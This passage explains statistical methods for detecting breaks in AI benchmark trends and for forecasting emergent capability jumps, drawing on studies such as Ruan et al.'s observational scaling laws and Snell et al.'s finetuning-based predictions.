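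Dependence between releases also reduces the information they provide. If the errors of neighbouring records correlate at 0.5, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 17 records provide about as much information about an average as six independent ones. The ordinary Chow test assumes independent errors, so it would detect breaks too often.

The early scores are particularly uncertain. In the data behind the April 2024 date, GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and where it falls largely determines whether 2023 looks like a stall. Dates can also be wrong. The same data set lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch's later table lists 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for one released in September. Removing the 132.3 score from May moves the estimated break by only about a month.

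Even perfect dates would not answer Lewis's objection that benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that Epoch's index moved to a Bayesian method in November 2026, so anyone extending these analyses should refit the whole series with one method instead of adding new scores to an old table.

### Do many benchmarks turn at the same time?

A combined index can show a break because a few benchmarks sped up sharply while the rest continued as before, so a break doesn't establish that ability rose in general. If one general ability sped up, benchmarks of different kinds should speed up at about the same date, after allowing for their different slopes.

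To test this, researchers can convert the scores to log-odds and give each benchmark its own trend and its own change of slope. They then compare three versions: no breaks, one date shared by all benchmarks, and a separate date for each. In this made-up example, the numbers are squared errors, scaled so that each benchmark has equal noise:

| Break date | Coding | Science | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
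| None | 22 | 19 | 20 | 61 |
| January | 10 | 14 | 20 | 44 |
| April | 12 | 11 | 13 | 36 |
| July | 18 | 12 | 10 | 40 |

April is the best shared date, with a total error of 36, which is 25 points lower than with no break. Separate dates would reduce the error by only 5 more points, to 31 (10 + 11 + 10), and would require two extra dates. A simulation is needed to test whether that extra improvement is larger than expected by chance.

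The simulation must keep each model's scores together. The benchmarks are all run on the same models, so one excellent release can raise every score at once, and treating the benchmarks as independent would make the evidence look far too strong. Researchers can resample whole models, or generate artificial scores whose errors are correlated across benchmarks as they are in the real data.

The benchmarks also need to cover the periods before and after the suspected break. A test that appeared in 2025 can't show what happened in 2024, and one that was already saturated by 2024 will show a false slowdown. Choosing only benchmarks published before the suspected date would reduce Lewis's problem but leave fewer to use. Epoch AI says the main limit on its own study was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

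None of Epoch AI's analyses is a joint test of this kind. The April 2026 study fitted each of its four measures separately. Three of them supported the same division between reasoning and non-reasoning models, which is suggestive, but the researchers supplied that division and did not estimate a shared date. When Epoch AI estimated the dates from the data, the ECI changed pace in April 2024 and METR's horizon in October. October is outside the ECI's 90% interval, but without an interval for METR's date, we cannot tell whether the two changed pace at different times.

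## Predicting a jump before it happens

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence requires that nobody could have predicted the ability from the trend of smaller models. Berti and colleagues point out that earlier definitions, from biology and physics, did not include this requirement. It is also the part of the definition that researchers can test most directly. If someone can predict from weak models alone where a score will rise sharply, the ability is not emergent by this definition, however steep the curve.

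### What a fair test needs

Forecasters have to fix the cut-off and set aside the stronger models before they look at those models' scores. Otherwise they can easily choose a cut-off that keeps a model or two from the rising part of the curve in the data they forecast from, which makes the forecast much easier.

Forecasters also have to report the error near the bend. Suppose a forecast for 20 held-out models misses by 1 point on the 18 that lie on flat parts of the curve and by 35 points on the two that lie on the steep part. The average error is only 4.4 points, although the forecast failed where accuracy mattered. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses relative error, the size of the miss divided by the true score, which has a different bias because it gives more weight to misses at low scores. Predicting 3% when the truth is 2% counts as a 50% error, while predicting 79% when the truth is 80%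 counts as about 1%. For a jump, the most informative figure is the distance between the predicted and actual bend, in compute or in time.

The test should also include tasks that stayed flat. If researchers chose only tasks that jumped, a method that predicted a jump for every task would look perfect.

### How little the flat stretch reveals

Suppose three models, released six months apart, score 2%, 3% and 5% on a benchmark where guessing scores zero. A forecaster converts the scores to log-odds (−3.89, −3.48 and −2.94), fits a straight line, which is the same as fitting a logistic curve, and finds where it reaches 50%. The table shows how the answer changes if one or two of the scores are off by a single point:

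| Scores | Time from the third model to 50% |
|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 5% | 3.1 years |
| 2%, 3%, 6% | 2.5 years |
| 2%, 3%, 4% | 4.4 years |
| 1%, 3%, 5% | 1.7 years |
| 3%, 3%, 5% | 5.7 years |
| 1%, 3%, 6% | 1.5 years |
| 3%, 3%, 4% | 10.8 years |

Errors of this size are common. On a test with 300 questions, a score of 3% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The choice of curve matters even more, because a straight line through the original percentages would not reach 50% for 15 years.

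Forecasting is much easier once scores have started to climb. If the three models had scored 20%, 30% and 40%, the logistic curve would reach 50% about five months after the third, and a one-point error in the first score would move that date by only two weeks. To forecast a jump while scores are still flat, researchers need information that those scores don't contain. PassUntil gets some of it by sampling many more answers. A second method uses the models' scores on other benchmarks, and a third trains small models on the task itself.

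### Borrowing information from other benchmarks

A model that scores close to zero on one task may score 40% on another, and the second score gives a measure of the model's progress. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) bases a forecasting method on this idea. It uses the scores of 77 public base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

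Their method has three steps. They first used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to three components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and all three together for about 97%. They didn't standardise the scores, so benchmarks with a wide spread of scores had more influence than in most of the factor analyses described earlier.

Next, they relate the components to training compute *C* within each family *f*, and finally they fit a logistic curve from the components to the target task:

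$$S\approx\theta_f\log C+\nu_f\qquad\qquad \text{score}\approx\sigma(\beta^{\top}S+\alpha)$$

Here *S* is a model's list of three component values, and *β* gives the weight of each component on the target task. The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some families get more ability out of the same compute. BLOOM, for example, scored 31% on MMLU after 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training, while Qwen1.5-4B scored 57% after about a seventh as much. No curve that rises with compute could fit both scores. The constants *α* and *β* are the same for every family, so all 77 models can help fit a single curve for the target task. Within most families, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

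For the main test, the team fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and held out the other 30. The test included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The held-out scores followed the predicted curves closely on all four. Forecasts based on training compute or model size were much less accurate. With so many models plotted, the supposed jumps also looked like steep but continuous curves.

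On another task from the same list, transcribing speech sounds into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast showed performance rising but didn't match how it actually rose. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skills this task needs.

The method meets some requirements of a fair test better than others. The default cut-off was based on compute rather than ability. On the arithmetic tasks, it included many models that were already close to perfect, so the team lowered it to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks. This made the test harder, but they did it after seeing the scores. They also tried a range of cut-offs, some based on compute and some on the target score. In seven of eight comparisons, predictions from the three components had much lower overall errors than predictions from compute or model size.

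A more important limitation is that the forecast requires the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. It can predict that a model with certain scores on MMLU and HumanEval will be able to unscramble words, but not when such a model will exist. For that, a forecaster would also have to predict the components from compute, and the constants for a new family are unknown until someone has tested some of its models. The results are therefore strong evidence that these jumps were not specific to one task. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have dated them in advance. (Kearns used this method as the rival to his own model when he predicted held-out benchmarks.)

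### Finetuning small models to see ahead

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the harder problem of predicting where a score would start to rise sharply, using only models that still scored at chance.

Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned models start to improve at a higher pre-training loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, so the improvement begins in weaker models. The more examples they used for finetuning, the earlier it began. They could therefore measure how this starting point moved as they reduced the number of examples, then extrapolate to the handful that fit in a prompt.

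In a simplified case, suppose the bend comes at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 finetuning examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. Each tenfold cut lowers it by 0.1, so with the ten examples in a prompt it should come at 2.0. A researcher could find this out with models that never reach a loss of 2.0. The curves that Snell and colleagues fitted are more flexible:

$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B\qquad\qquad E=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

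The first equation describes a line that stays flat at *B* until the pre-training loss *L* falls below the bend *E*, then rises with slope *A*. The second gives the bend as a function of *D*, the number of examples, with *k*, *α* and *C* estimated from the data.

They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, and checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four predicted bends fell within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the most advanced 3-billion-parameter checkpoints step by step to see how far ahead a forecast would still have succeeded. The table also converts these leads into time, assuming that the compute of the largest training runs doubles every nine months. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites this rate from earlier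 work.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 8 months |

A year and a half of warning would be useful, but these are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and three of the small checkpoints had already just passed the bend, although they scored below 3%. The team also chose four benchmarks on which they knew larger models had improved sharply, so the study can't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes.

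The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous for large models, whose loss falls slowly with size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They estimated that the bend lay about 0.15 below the loss of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. On their scaling curve, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. An error of 0.1 at that level would change the predicted size by a factor of two to three. They gave a range of 250 to 500 billion parameters, but no one can check it without a far larger model trained on the Llama 2 data.

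They don't know why finetuning moves the bend. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks, because finetuning on limited data often does little for general ability.

### Seeing further when small models sometimes succeed

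Forecasts can reach much further when small models have a measurable success rate. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), researchers fitted a curve relating pass rate to compute, using only models below a compute cap, and predicted the pass rate of the model that used the most compute. They repeated this with different caps. Forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the constants in the curve became unreliable.

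At the same doubling rate, a hundredfold lead would be about five years. But the result comes from one set of models and one benchmark, and the curve assumes that each model sometimes succeeds. Snell and colleagues note that GPT-4's developers predicted some of its capabilities from even further ahead, using models with a thousandth of the compute, but performance on those capabilities had already started to climb.

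### Single tasks and averages

Most people who forecast benchmarks predict an average over many tasks, which is easier than predicting a single task. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is an early example of the direct approach, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes as fitting accuracy straight to compute. Ruan and colleagues note that Owen pooled public models from different families, even though the families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

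Averaging across tasks can improve forecasts. In Ruan and colleagues' results, training compute predicted performance poorly on single emergent tasks but reasonably well on the BIG-Bench Hard average. They think averaging cancelled out noise.

If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points, and the misses are independent, the forecast for the average will miss by about 3 points. If the misses correlate at 0.25, because a model that does better than forecast on one task tends to do so on others, the forecast for the average will miss by about 8 points. Jumps on single tasks also even out in an average, as single skills do in the quantization model, so a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which task will jump next. A forecaster can therefore predict the average well and still know nothing about any particular dangerous ability.

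### Trends that change shape

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against routine forecasting. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who trained models of several sizes on different collections of text. A simple exponential curve relating scores to loss fitted only 18 tasks, or 39%. As models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

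Some of the 61% of tasks may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues count a task as a breakthrough if an S-shaped curve describes it better than the simple curve, and Ruan and colleagues expect that S shape. But an S-shaped curve doesn't help predict tasks where scores rise and then fall.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend could depend on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the text on which researchers measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of web text, followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

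The testing set-up also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but rose cleanly in a second study, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The team left out SIQA because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct. Some irregular curves may therefore come from faulty tests or narrow samples.

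More recent results are mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the relation between loss and ability stays the same across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data doesn't change. This fits the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found when the data did change, and it suggests that loss thresholds may hold within one developer's series of models but not between developers. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. Those benchmarks may be among the more predictable ones, however. Developers who want forecasts can choose such tests, but that doesn't help people who need to forecast a specific dangerous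 ability, which may not follow a predictable curve.

### Forecasts and later models

All these tests withhold results that already existed. A forecast published before the models appear is better evidence, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, then checked them against 20 newer models available by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves for the emergent tasks remained accurate. On GSM8K, forecasts for models that answered without writing out their reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, though still better than forecasts based on compute. The check covered only four months, and the strongest new models were probably well past the point where scores on the older tasks start to rise sharply. It also used the new models' scores on the standard benchmarks, so it tested whether those scores predict performance on other tasks,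 not when models would reach a given level.

Pimpale and colleagues did try to predict timing. They compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark, using 38 models and an expanding window. Some went straight from release date or compute to the score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from users' votes. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

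| Step in between | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used the date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. This fits the evidence for a strong common factor. The errors were measured on only a few models, because only the leading models at the time counted.

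In February 2025, the team used dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 87% for the best publicly known agents. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that use more computing power when answering.

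A forecast like this is hard to check because scores depend on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's own scaffold and 62% with the best public one. A later model's published score can test the 54% figure only if the model ran with the same three tools and 50-message limit.

Language models can also make the forecasts. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict benchmark scores from written descriptions of the experiments. Its predictions were off by 14.8 points on average for 1,523 results from 2025, after its training data ended, and by almost exactly as much for older results. It was better at predicting which of two scores would be higher, especially when the gap was large. An average error this large is too big to tell whether a model will be just before or just after a sharp rise in scores.

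*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to spotting a jump, predicting how the score in a single run would continue. Across eight data sources, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better overall than repeating the last score. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full background of a run raised its error by 27%. On flat stretches, the models predicted gains that did not happen. A forecaster who always expects a jump will eventually be right about some tasks, so a proper trial would register forecasts for many tasks on which current models are at chance, and count false alarms as well as correctly predicted jumps.
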